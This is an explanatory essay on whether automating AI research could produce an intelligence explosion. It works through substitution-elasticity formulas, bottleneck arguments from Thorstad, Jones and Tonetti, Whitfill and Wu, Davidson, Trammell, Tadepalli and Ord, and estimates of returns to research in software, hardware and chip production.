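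AI can also lead scientists to study neglected topics. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured. AlphaFold 2 had learned from those measurements.

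## What happens when one input to research does not improve?

A system that has mastered many fields may still be short of something its research needs, such as chips, measurements or time. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it often use the same formula to calculate how much such a shortage would matter, but they get different answers because they put in different numbers.

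### The formula

The formula combines two inputs whose elasticity of substitution stays constant. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, and L the thinking that people and AI systems put into research. Choose units in which both equal 1 today. The effective research in a year, Y, is then:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and a is the weight of computing power. A weight of 50 per cent means that 1 per cent more computing power would raise today's output by about 0.5 per cent.

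With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (a/K + (1 − a)/L)

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and computing power stays at 1. If the amount of thinking rises tenfold, Y rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If thinking rises without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and Y approaches 2. The first tenfold rise therefore produces about four-fifths of the gain possible from extra thinking.

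At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a). The same tenfold rise then multiplies output by 3.2, and output has no ceiling. For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity | Weight of the fixed input | Output after a tenfold rise in the other input | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 7.4 | 10,000 |
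| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | none |
| 1 | 10% | 7.9 | none |

Even an input with a small weight can severely limit output. At an elasticity of 0.1, a fixed input with a weight of only 10 per cent would cap output at 1.3 times today's level. A fixed input also matters more as the other input grows. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 1 per cent more computing power raises output by half a per cent at first, but by about 0.9 per cent after the tenfold rise in thinking.

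### Thorstad's slowest step

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning against Good's argument. He borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes, they can make the whole algorithm at most ten times faster.

This is the case in the table with a weight of 10 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, and nobody can shorten 10 of them. Making the rest ten times faster cuts the total to 19 minutes, so the program runs 5.3 times as fast. Making the rest instantaneous still leaves 10 minutes.

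Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. In a famous model from 1960, world population reached infinity by 2026.

Thorstad first says that a single bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion and later that it would halt one. His example supports only the first claim. A loop that ran ten times as fast as today's research would do a decade's work in its first year, even if it never sped up. The example also assumes that the slow step can't be removed, but programmers often speed up a program by finding a method that doesn't need its slowest step.

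### Weak links in past automation

The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model is the basis of the growth law, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) treats important parts of the American economy as collections of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. It finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The figures are preliminary. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reprinted the abstract of an earlier draft, which gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure.

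On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to a summary of the economists' talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), about half of past economic growth came from automation.

This history supports both sides. Machines improved rapidly for decades without growth exploding, which is what one would expect if the tasks left to people limited growth. But people also kept automating those tasks, so a weak link doesn't have to remain one. Charles Jones says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

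The resulting forecasts are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes Jones and Tonetti's projections that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The formula helps explain how AI could improve greatly with little effect on the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of an input with a weight of 2 per cent raises output by only about 2 per cent. But thinking surely has a much larger weight in AI research than in the economy as a whole, so we can infer little from these forecasts about how fast AI itself might improve.

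### Can thinking replace computing power?

A software intelligence explosion requires a growing AI workforce to keep making progress with the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether this is possible. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips.

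Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during these years. A laboratory that can easily use computing power in place of people should respond by buying much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, meaning that computing power per employee rises by 2.58 per cent when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If that estimate is right, a large enough AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

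But larger models may need larger experiments, so for their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its leading models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for left and right shoes.

The estimates differ because computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while these large experiments became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they were buying computing power, that share grew as the price fell, which suggests that computing power can replace other inputs. But if they were really buying large experiments, it grew as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't manage without them.

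The data are too weak to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for the computing power that laboratories used for research. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the laboratories used for training. This assumption kept the number of large experiments constant, although it was one of the two inputs they were studying.

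The higher estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research if one input does not improve. With equal weights on the inputs, that ceiling would be roughly 300 times today's pace, so progress could still speed up a great deal.

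In Whitfill and Wu's model, software can improve explosively if the elasticity is above 1 and λ is greater than β, as in the growth law. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because even a human workforce that never grew could then cause an explosion.

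### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other parts of the economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If cognitive labor and compute have equal weights, these estimates imply that AI research could become between 2 and 100 times as fast.

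He warns that such estimates often come from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of only about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. In the formula, doubling one of two equally important inputs raises output by 39 per cent at an elasticity of 0.8 and by 41 per cent at an elasticity of 1. Few studies could detect that difference, yet the lower elasticity implies a ceiling of 16 times the starting output and the higher one implies no ceiling. By the same reasoning, evidence from small changes can't show that AI research has no ceiling.

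Researchers might also need less computing power for each experiment. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic would reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed.

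That reply is weaker if, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some software progress depended on growing computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from a few methods that work better on larger training runs. If so, laboratories may have managed with fewer large experiments only because their training runs kept growing.

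Most estimates of the elasticity also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee at a laboratory were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the formula leaves out the effect of research skill, since a better researcher may choose more useful experiments and run fewer of them.

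Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would make the ceiling at least about 30 times today's pace. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software could improve enough within a year for the same chips to do 100,000 times as much training. These numbers are his judgement, and he calls the analysis a rough research note.

### How many researchers can work at once?

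Extra researchers can also run short of ways to divide the work. The growth law assumes that doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that at any given time there must be a limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

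He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. AI research has similar delays, since many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find a way to combine their results.

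Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or machines work in parallel. For example, a good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets more of them work on the same project. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

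If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, an intelligence explosion can proceed as the growth law predicts. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, though AI may still progress faster than before.

AI researchers can work on this bottleneck directly, unlike a shortage of chips. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to an explosion, but he says we can't predict how soon from past growth rates. Researchers were usually scarcer than ways to use them, so nobody knows what happens when they are abundant. He suggests giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

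### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Automating the task that causes a bottleneck is another way to remove it, but the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* why this isn't enough by itself. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and a company has a fixed number of researchers and chips. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, or by doing the same tasks with less computing power.

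Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 900 more. If the AI learns to do every task but takes as much computing power to run as before, the company still has the equivalent of only 1,000 researchers. That is ten times as many as it started with, but the number stops growing because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Now suppose that the AI keeps getting cheaper to run but can do only 90 per cent of the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the company can do at most 100 times as much research as its 100 people could do alone. This is ten times the ceiling in Thorstad's example, because all 100 researchers can move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, giving each of those tasks ten times as many people as before. If only 1 per cent of the tasks needed people, the ceiling would be 10,000 times what they could do alone.

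An explosion therefore requires AI to spread to new tasks and become cheaper, both fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that only people can do keeps shrinking quickly.

Tadepalli then compares these conditions with recent progress. He estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks from data published by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. He estimates how quickly AI is getting cheaper from the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

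He expresses each kind of progress as a ratio that must be above 1 for an explosion. The ratio is 3.45 for taking on new tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper. When he varied the uncertain figures at random, both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases, and the ratio for getting cheaper was the lower one in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion.

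If this is right, the tasks that AI can't yet do are less of an obstacle than the cost of running it. But Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of how long they take people, shortest first. Deciding which experiment to run may take an experienced researcher only five minutes but be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

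### Who has to supply the training data?

Training data is a useful test of the interdependence objection, because much of it records what people in other fields know. In July 2026, the news publication Transformer made the case for a serious bottleneck in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The article quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, who expects a shortage of data to delay automated AI research itself. Designing experiments, running huge computing centres and making chips all depend on tacit knowledge.

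Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He suspects that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would eventually add up to several years. Peter McIntyre's company, which builds practice tasks for AI systems, already has a similar problem. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, it needs experts at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire.

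Patel thinks machine-learning researchers can make most improvements to data themselves. He relies on *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han. They trained small language models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel says the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text.

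In the same study, better data helped old and new model designs by similar amounts, and adding the separate effects of data and design explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. This is a small test for bottlenecks, because better data would have done little for old designs if those designs had been holding everything back.

These results cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, and they didn't test whether artificial text can substitute for more human writing. Filtering also works only on text that somebody has already written. The web pages in these datasets came from people in every field, so the study shows that machine-learning researchers can make better use of existing knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can do without new knowledge.

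A few months earlier, Patel had made a quite different claim about later training. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, he said that models need enormous numbers of expert examples for every skill, produced by at least hundreds of specialists. Even teaching a model to turn old documents into polished Word files takes specialists. The two claims are compatible if machine-learning researchers can improve general text by themselves but need other people to teach particular skills. In that case, his reply to the objection works only if future systems learn new skills from far fewer examples.

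Davidson expects them to. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that AI researchers would develop better learning methods inside a data centre. Like Patel, he expects these methods to carry over to other fields. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded themselves for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Reed also expects collecting the recordings to take months. Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about how many failed attempts would follow.

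Davidson accepts that a lack of data would slow an explosion. Today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written so much about them, but nobody would have written about a method that an AI had just invented. He thinks this would slow every step by about the same proportion, perhaps 50 per cent, so each step would still be quicker than the one before.

A delay of that kind leaves b unchanged in the growth law, but a delay that kept growing would change it. Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The acceleration would disappear if problems with data stretched each doubling by a further 31 per cent compared with the one before. Davidson expects the delay to shrink as systems come to need less data, but he agrees with Reed that a shortage of data could significantly postpone the point at which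 AI can do AI research without people.

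## When do linked fields speed each other up?

A shortage of data or chips slows AI research. But AI can help engineers design better chips, and better chips let a company run more AI. When two fields each make research in the other more productive, their interdependence can speed up both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues used a model of many linked fields to work out how strong such links have to be. Chan and colleagues relied on this model when they argued that automation could overcome bottlenecks.

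### Software and hardware

The simplest case has two fields, AI software and the hardware it runs on. Ideas get harder to find in both. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in software lowers software's growth rate by 1 per cent of its current value, while each 1 per cent improvement in hardware lowers hardware's growth rate by 0.2 per cent of its current value. On its own, each field would slow down, software much faster than hardware.

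A spillover of 0.5 from one field to another means that a 1 per cent improvement in the first raises the second's growth rate by 0.5 per cent. Growth becomes explosive if the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two rates of diminishing returns, which here is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 in each direction are enough, because their product is 0.25, but spillovers of 0.4 give only 0.16.

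Whether both fields speed up depends on how fast hardware is improving compared with software. With spillovers of 0.5, software speeds up only if hardware is improving more than twice as fast as software, because half of hardware's gain then outweighs software's own diminishing returns. Hardware speeds up only if it is improving less than 2.5 times as fast as software. Between those limits, both fields speed up. With spillovers of 0.4, software speeds up only if hardware is improving more than 2.5 times as fast, and hardware speeds up only if it is improving less than twice as fast, so both can't speed up at once.

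So progress in two linked fields can accelerate even if it would slow down in each field alone. This makes part of the objection a reason to expect faster progress, because the more each field depends on the other, the larger the spillovers between them are likely to be. But both fields must be able to respond to each other's advances. If hardware stopped improving, software progress would slow down however large the spillovers were.

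Passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast. Suppose software starts by improving at 10 per cent a year and hardware at about 21 per cent. With spillovers of 0.5, these equations reach infinity after 140 years. With spillovers of 0.6 and hardware starting at 20 per cent, they take 50 years.

It would also be hard to tell which side of the threshold we were on. If hardware started at the pace that keeps the two fields in step, then after 20 years software would be improving at 11.7 per cent a year with spillovers of 0.5, and at 8.8 per cent with spillovers of 0.4. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and fades in the second, but the two paths would look much alike for decades. Ord points out that, in general, the behaviour of such loops is extremely sensitive near the threshold, while our measurements of AI ability are rough.

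### How much automation an explosion needs

Automation can create the spillovers. The amount of work AI can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by the amount of hardware available to run it. Let p be the automation share in software research (the fraction of its tasks that AI does) and q the share in hardware research. For now, assume that the speed of research is proportional to research effort and that the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work is 1.

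A 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware then adds p per cent to the effort in software research and q per cent to the effort in hardware research. Each field gets a spillover from the other, and it also helps itself, which offsets some of its diminishing returns. Software's rate falls from 1 to 1 − p, and hardware's falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − q. The test for an explosion becomes:

p × q > (1 − p) × (0.2 − q)

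Multiplying out the brackets and dividing by 0.2 leaves something much simpler:

p + 5q > 1

The 5 is 1 divided by hardware's rate of 0.2. It is also the number of times hardware doubles when hardware research effort doubles, so it is the same quantity as r in the growth law.

Davidson and colleagues extend the model to the rest of the economy. Besides software and hardware, they include general research, which makes everything else more productive, and the production of goods. These matter because a richer economy can pay for more research and buy more chips. With their estimates, growth becomes explosive if:

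software share + 5 × hardware share + 0.53 × general research share + production share > 1

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks it has to do |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four | 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low. AI would reach them by doing half the work in software research and a little over a tenth of the work in hardware research. If AI did all the work in software research but none elsewhere, it would be right at the threshold, so the outcome may depend on how much AI also helps in other fields.

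Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in each of the other areas. The sum is 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or about 1.33, and growth in the simulation reaches infinity within six years. They fitted the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, so it starts at a much faster pace than the 10 per cent in the example above.

The six years are better read as the point at which the equations must stop working than as a forecast. Models of this kind describe growth in the amount of work that AI can do with its computing power, which Ord would rather call a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. He thinks this may understate what would happen, because researchers could also make AI cleverer, not just cheaper to run. But he points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of system good at work with no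 clear way to score the result. A company could then have as many AI workers as it liked and still lack some abilities.

### Where the numbers come from

These results depend heavily on the hardware weight of 5, which is consistent with a study that people usually cite as bad news for technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the progress of various industries, products and firms with the number of people doing the research. Research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

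The number of researchers grew 18-fold, but chips improved by a factor of millions over the same period. An early draft of the study found that research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Since chips kept improving at a steady rate, research effort must have been rising about as fast as productivity fell. At 6.8 per cent a year, effort doubles in about ten years, and chips double five times in that time.

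Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a fair objection to the gloomier reading. Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. It would be odd to expect the next doubling to take no more work than the first, and steady exponential growth is only one of many patterns we might have taken as normal.

A feedback loop depends on the gains outrunning the extra effort, and in chips they did so by a wide margin. But the loop would depend on future returns. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from about 5. If thinking makes up 60 per cent of what goes into hardware research, and equipment and materials the rest, the return on thinking alone is about 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow a company to train more capable models. They then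 cut it to about 4 because the easier improvements have gone, and allow for a further fall because experts believe that present chip technology is approaching its physical limits. They still expect a figure comfortably above 1, but most of these steps are guesses.

The weight of 1 for software is less certain, though it matters more to a company that can't automate chip research. It is based on chess engines and computer vision, not large language models. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates a return of 0.825 for chess, which would be too low for software progress to explode by itself. For computer vision, its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

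Their chess estimate uses Stockfish, an open-source program that developers have updated frequently since 2013. They measured how much less computing the newer versions need to play as well as the older ones. Progress jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI. Most of the research behind neural networks had nothing to do with chess, so counting only the people working on Stockfish would leave out much of the research that improved it.

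Erdil and colleagues note that a count of researchers may leave out better equipment or more computing power for experiments, in which case it overstates the researchers' productivity. But a count limited to one field can grow much faster than a broader count, because a new field starts with so few people, and this faster growth makes each researcher look less productive. They call the evidence from chess weak. They also found that in many cases no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

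They also rate the method that Bloom and colleagues used, which divides the growth of output by the growth of research effort, as good only for rough estimates. The method works only where the relevant researchers can be counted. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to add up the research behind them. They considered many cases and dropped most of them for similar reasons. We are therefore least likely to have estimates for the fields that depend most on other fields.

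If the software weight were 0.825, the figure for chess, the sum in the simulation would fall from 1.33 to about 1.15, which is still enough for an explosion, though a slower one. The sum would be less than 1 only if the weight were below about 0.67, which is lower than the estimates for both chess and computer vision. However, Ho and Whitfill warn in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve them.

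### When some tasks stay with people

The low thresholds depend on the assumption that AI and human work can replace each other fairly easily. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, AI that does 20 per cent of the tasks in a field has the same influence on the field's progress whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion, which is hard to believe. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that people still do become the scarce input, and extra AI work has less and less influence.

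Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field and starts out doing as much work as humans. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1 per cent more AI work raises the field's research effort by 0.5 per cent. After AI work has grown a hundredfold, another 1 per cent raises it by only about 0.01 per cent. AI still does half the tasks, but its effective share of the field in the test for an explosion has fallen from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

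If the automated share stays fixed below 100 per cent, then, growth may speed up for a while but won't explode, because the sum in the test keeps shrinking until it drops below 1. The low thresholds can't apply for long if automation stops there.

Davidson and colleagues find that the explosion returns if automation keeps spreading fast enough. Each time AI work grows by some factor relative to human work, the ratio of tasks that AI can't do to tasks that it can must fall by that factor raised to the power of 1 minus the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the ratio must fall tenfold when AI work grows a hundredfold relative to human work.

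| AI work relative to human work | Tasks AI must do at an elasticity of 0.5 | Tasks AI must do at an elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times | 91% | 72% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9% | 94% |

At each step down the table, AI keeps the same influence on research as at the start. We don't know whether AI could keep up with the middle column. Tadepalli estimated that AI can take over about 60 per cent of the remaining research work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. At that rate, two and a half doublings would reduce the remaining work about tenfold, which would be enough if AI work grew no more than a hundredfold in the meantime. But he was estimating progress on AI research, most of which happens on computers, so we can learn little from his figures about how fast AI could take over the work of people who build and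 repair machines in a chip factory.

Some tasks might never be automated, perhaps because the law requires a person to do them. In that case the explosion must eventually end, but it could still go far enough to be worrying. If one task in a thousand always needed a person and the elasticity was 0.5, research effort could rise to a million times what the same people could manage alone.

That ceiling is so high partly because people can move to the tasks that are left, as in Tadepalli's model. Laboratory equipment is less flexible, since a spare microscope can't be used as a furnace. The basic version of the model leaves equipment out and treats research as if it took only human and AI labour.

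Leaving out equipment may not matter much for software, though it does ignore the chips needed for experiments. In hardware research it is a large omission, as the long wait for a bright enough light source in EUV lithography shows. If equipment accounts for 40 per cent of what goes into hardware research, the weight on AI's share of the thinking falls from 5 to 3, and the threshold for hardware alone rises from 20 to 33 per cent. These figures assume an elasticity of 1. With a lower elasticity, equipment that didn't improve would eventually stop the acceleration, however much of the thinking AI did.

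A growing economy would also build more equipment, and AI might help to design it. The omission is therefore less serious over 20 years than over two. Over the six years of the simulation, its seriousness depends largely on how quickly new equipment could arrive.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations for linked fields assume that an improvement in one field helps the others at once, but real improvements take time to spread. Ord showed in August 2026 that growth can't reach infinity if each round of the loop has a minimum length, so the delay matters a lot for a loop that passes through factories.

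He calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. For example, an AI system might design a better chip, and the loop is complete when that chip is running the AI that designs the next one. To reach infinity by some date, the process has to go round the loop infinitely many times before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for them all to fit.

If the first loop takes one year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into two years, so growth can reach infinity by then even if each loop adds only a small fixed amount. If the loops instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, no matter how much AI improves in each loop.

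An example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the computer scientists who first modelled an intelligence explosion, shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI researchers run on chips whose speed doubles in two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. Now suppose that no loop can ever take less than a certain time, because somebody has to make the new chips and install them:

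| Shortest possible loop | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – |
| 6 months | 16 times | about 65,000 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 512 times |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4 times | 32 times |

Once the loop reaches its minimum, chips improve at a constant exponential rate. But the rate can still be very high, and with a six-month minimum the chips improve about 2,000 times as much in ten years as they would have without AI. (The example ignores diminishing returns, which would slow all of these cases.)

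Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Generation times vary with the kind of improvement. Designing a successor to EUV lithography might take decades, while improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take seconds.

A company can't rely on the fastest loops alone, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If a model keeps rewriting its own scaffold and nothing else changes, Ord expects some gains and then very little. The same presumably happens one level up, where better training methods eventually need better chips. This resembles the objection that fields have to advance together, except that the faster loops can still make progress until they run out of improvements to find. The slower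 loops then determine how long it takes before more improvements become possible.

Hardware has by far the largest weight in the sum that determines whether growth explodes, but it also has some of the longest loops. The quickest way to get better hardware is to design a new chip that an existing factory can make. Building a new factory takes longer, and developing a new way of printing circuits takes longest. AI can shorten the thinking part of each loop. If a new chip took 24 months, 18 of them for design, even instant design would leave six months, so the loop could become at most four times as fast. Thinking is probably a smaller share of the time it takes to build a factory.

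Until better chips arrived, an AI company could rely only on software, which by itself is close to the borderline for an explosion. Progress might therefore come in bursts, with software improving quickly, slowing as the easier gains run out, and speeding up again when new hardware arrives. The six-year simulation leaves out these delays. If they are long, the links to hardware and the rest of the economy may still be strong enough for an explosion but too slow to produce one in six years.

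Ord expects AI to shorten the loops at first, so that growth accelerates. Once the loops reach their minimum length, he expects growth to continue at a high but constant rate until AI approaches some limit and levels off. He warns against taking comfort from the fact that growth would not become infinite, because even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

Ord's results also mean that we can't tell whether growth will reach infinity by measuring returns over a few years. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after is accelerating, but would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Returns above 1 are still some evidence that acceleration will continue. He suggests also tracking how long each loop takes and how much shorter it might become, and thinks governments might require AI companies to report this.

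### Odds for three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill tried to judge how likely three loops are to speed up over time once AI has taken over all the work in them. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more chips. Each loop involves more of the physical world than the one before.

| Loop | Return (r) | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
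|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | about 80% | about 90% |

The software figure reflects mixed evidence on returns. Besides the estimates for chess and computer vision, this evidence includes estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best way to use limited resources, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. The figure for chip production rests on a simpler argument. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the return is about 1 even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but in the past new methods of extraction have more than made up for scarcity.

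The combined odds are higher because the returns add up when the loops run together. If the three odds were independent, the chance that at least one loop would accelerate would be about 97 per cent. They estimate 90 per cent because the loops could all fail for the same reason. For example, if research in many fields is already limited by something other than intelligence, extra intelligence would do little for any of them. This is the interdependence objection, and here it is a reason the odds for all three loops might be too high at once.

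These odds are judgements from a self-described rough note. They don't independently support the model of linked fields, because Tom Davidson worked on both the note and the model, and the note draws on mathematics by two of the economists who built the model with him. The odds apply only if AI and robots can do all the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so the real chances are lower.

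The loops most likely to accelerate are also the ones that depend most on mines, factories and construction. Acceleration here means only that each step takes less time than the last, and the steps can be very long. The note's example is the human population, which grew faster as more people came up with more ways to produce food. Its growth accelerated for nearly two thousand years, but for most of that time the change was too slow for anyone alive to notice. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, another 660 to double again, and only 40 to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

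## Can more intelligence replace experiments, factories and institutions?

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. Thinkism is his name for the belief that people can solve problems just by thinking hard enough about them. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. He also says that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. A simulated cell can run fast, he argues, but somebody has to check it against living cells, which can't be sped up.

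Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and argues only against instant discoveries. His conclusion that readers can relax doesn't follow, because science could move ten times as fast as it does now without anyone curing a disease in a day.

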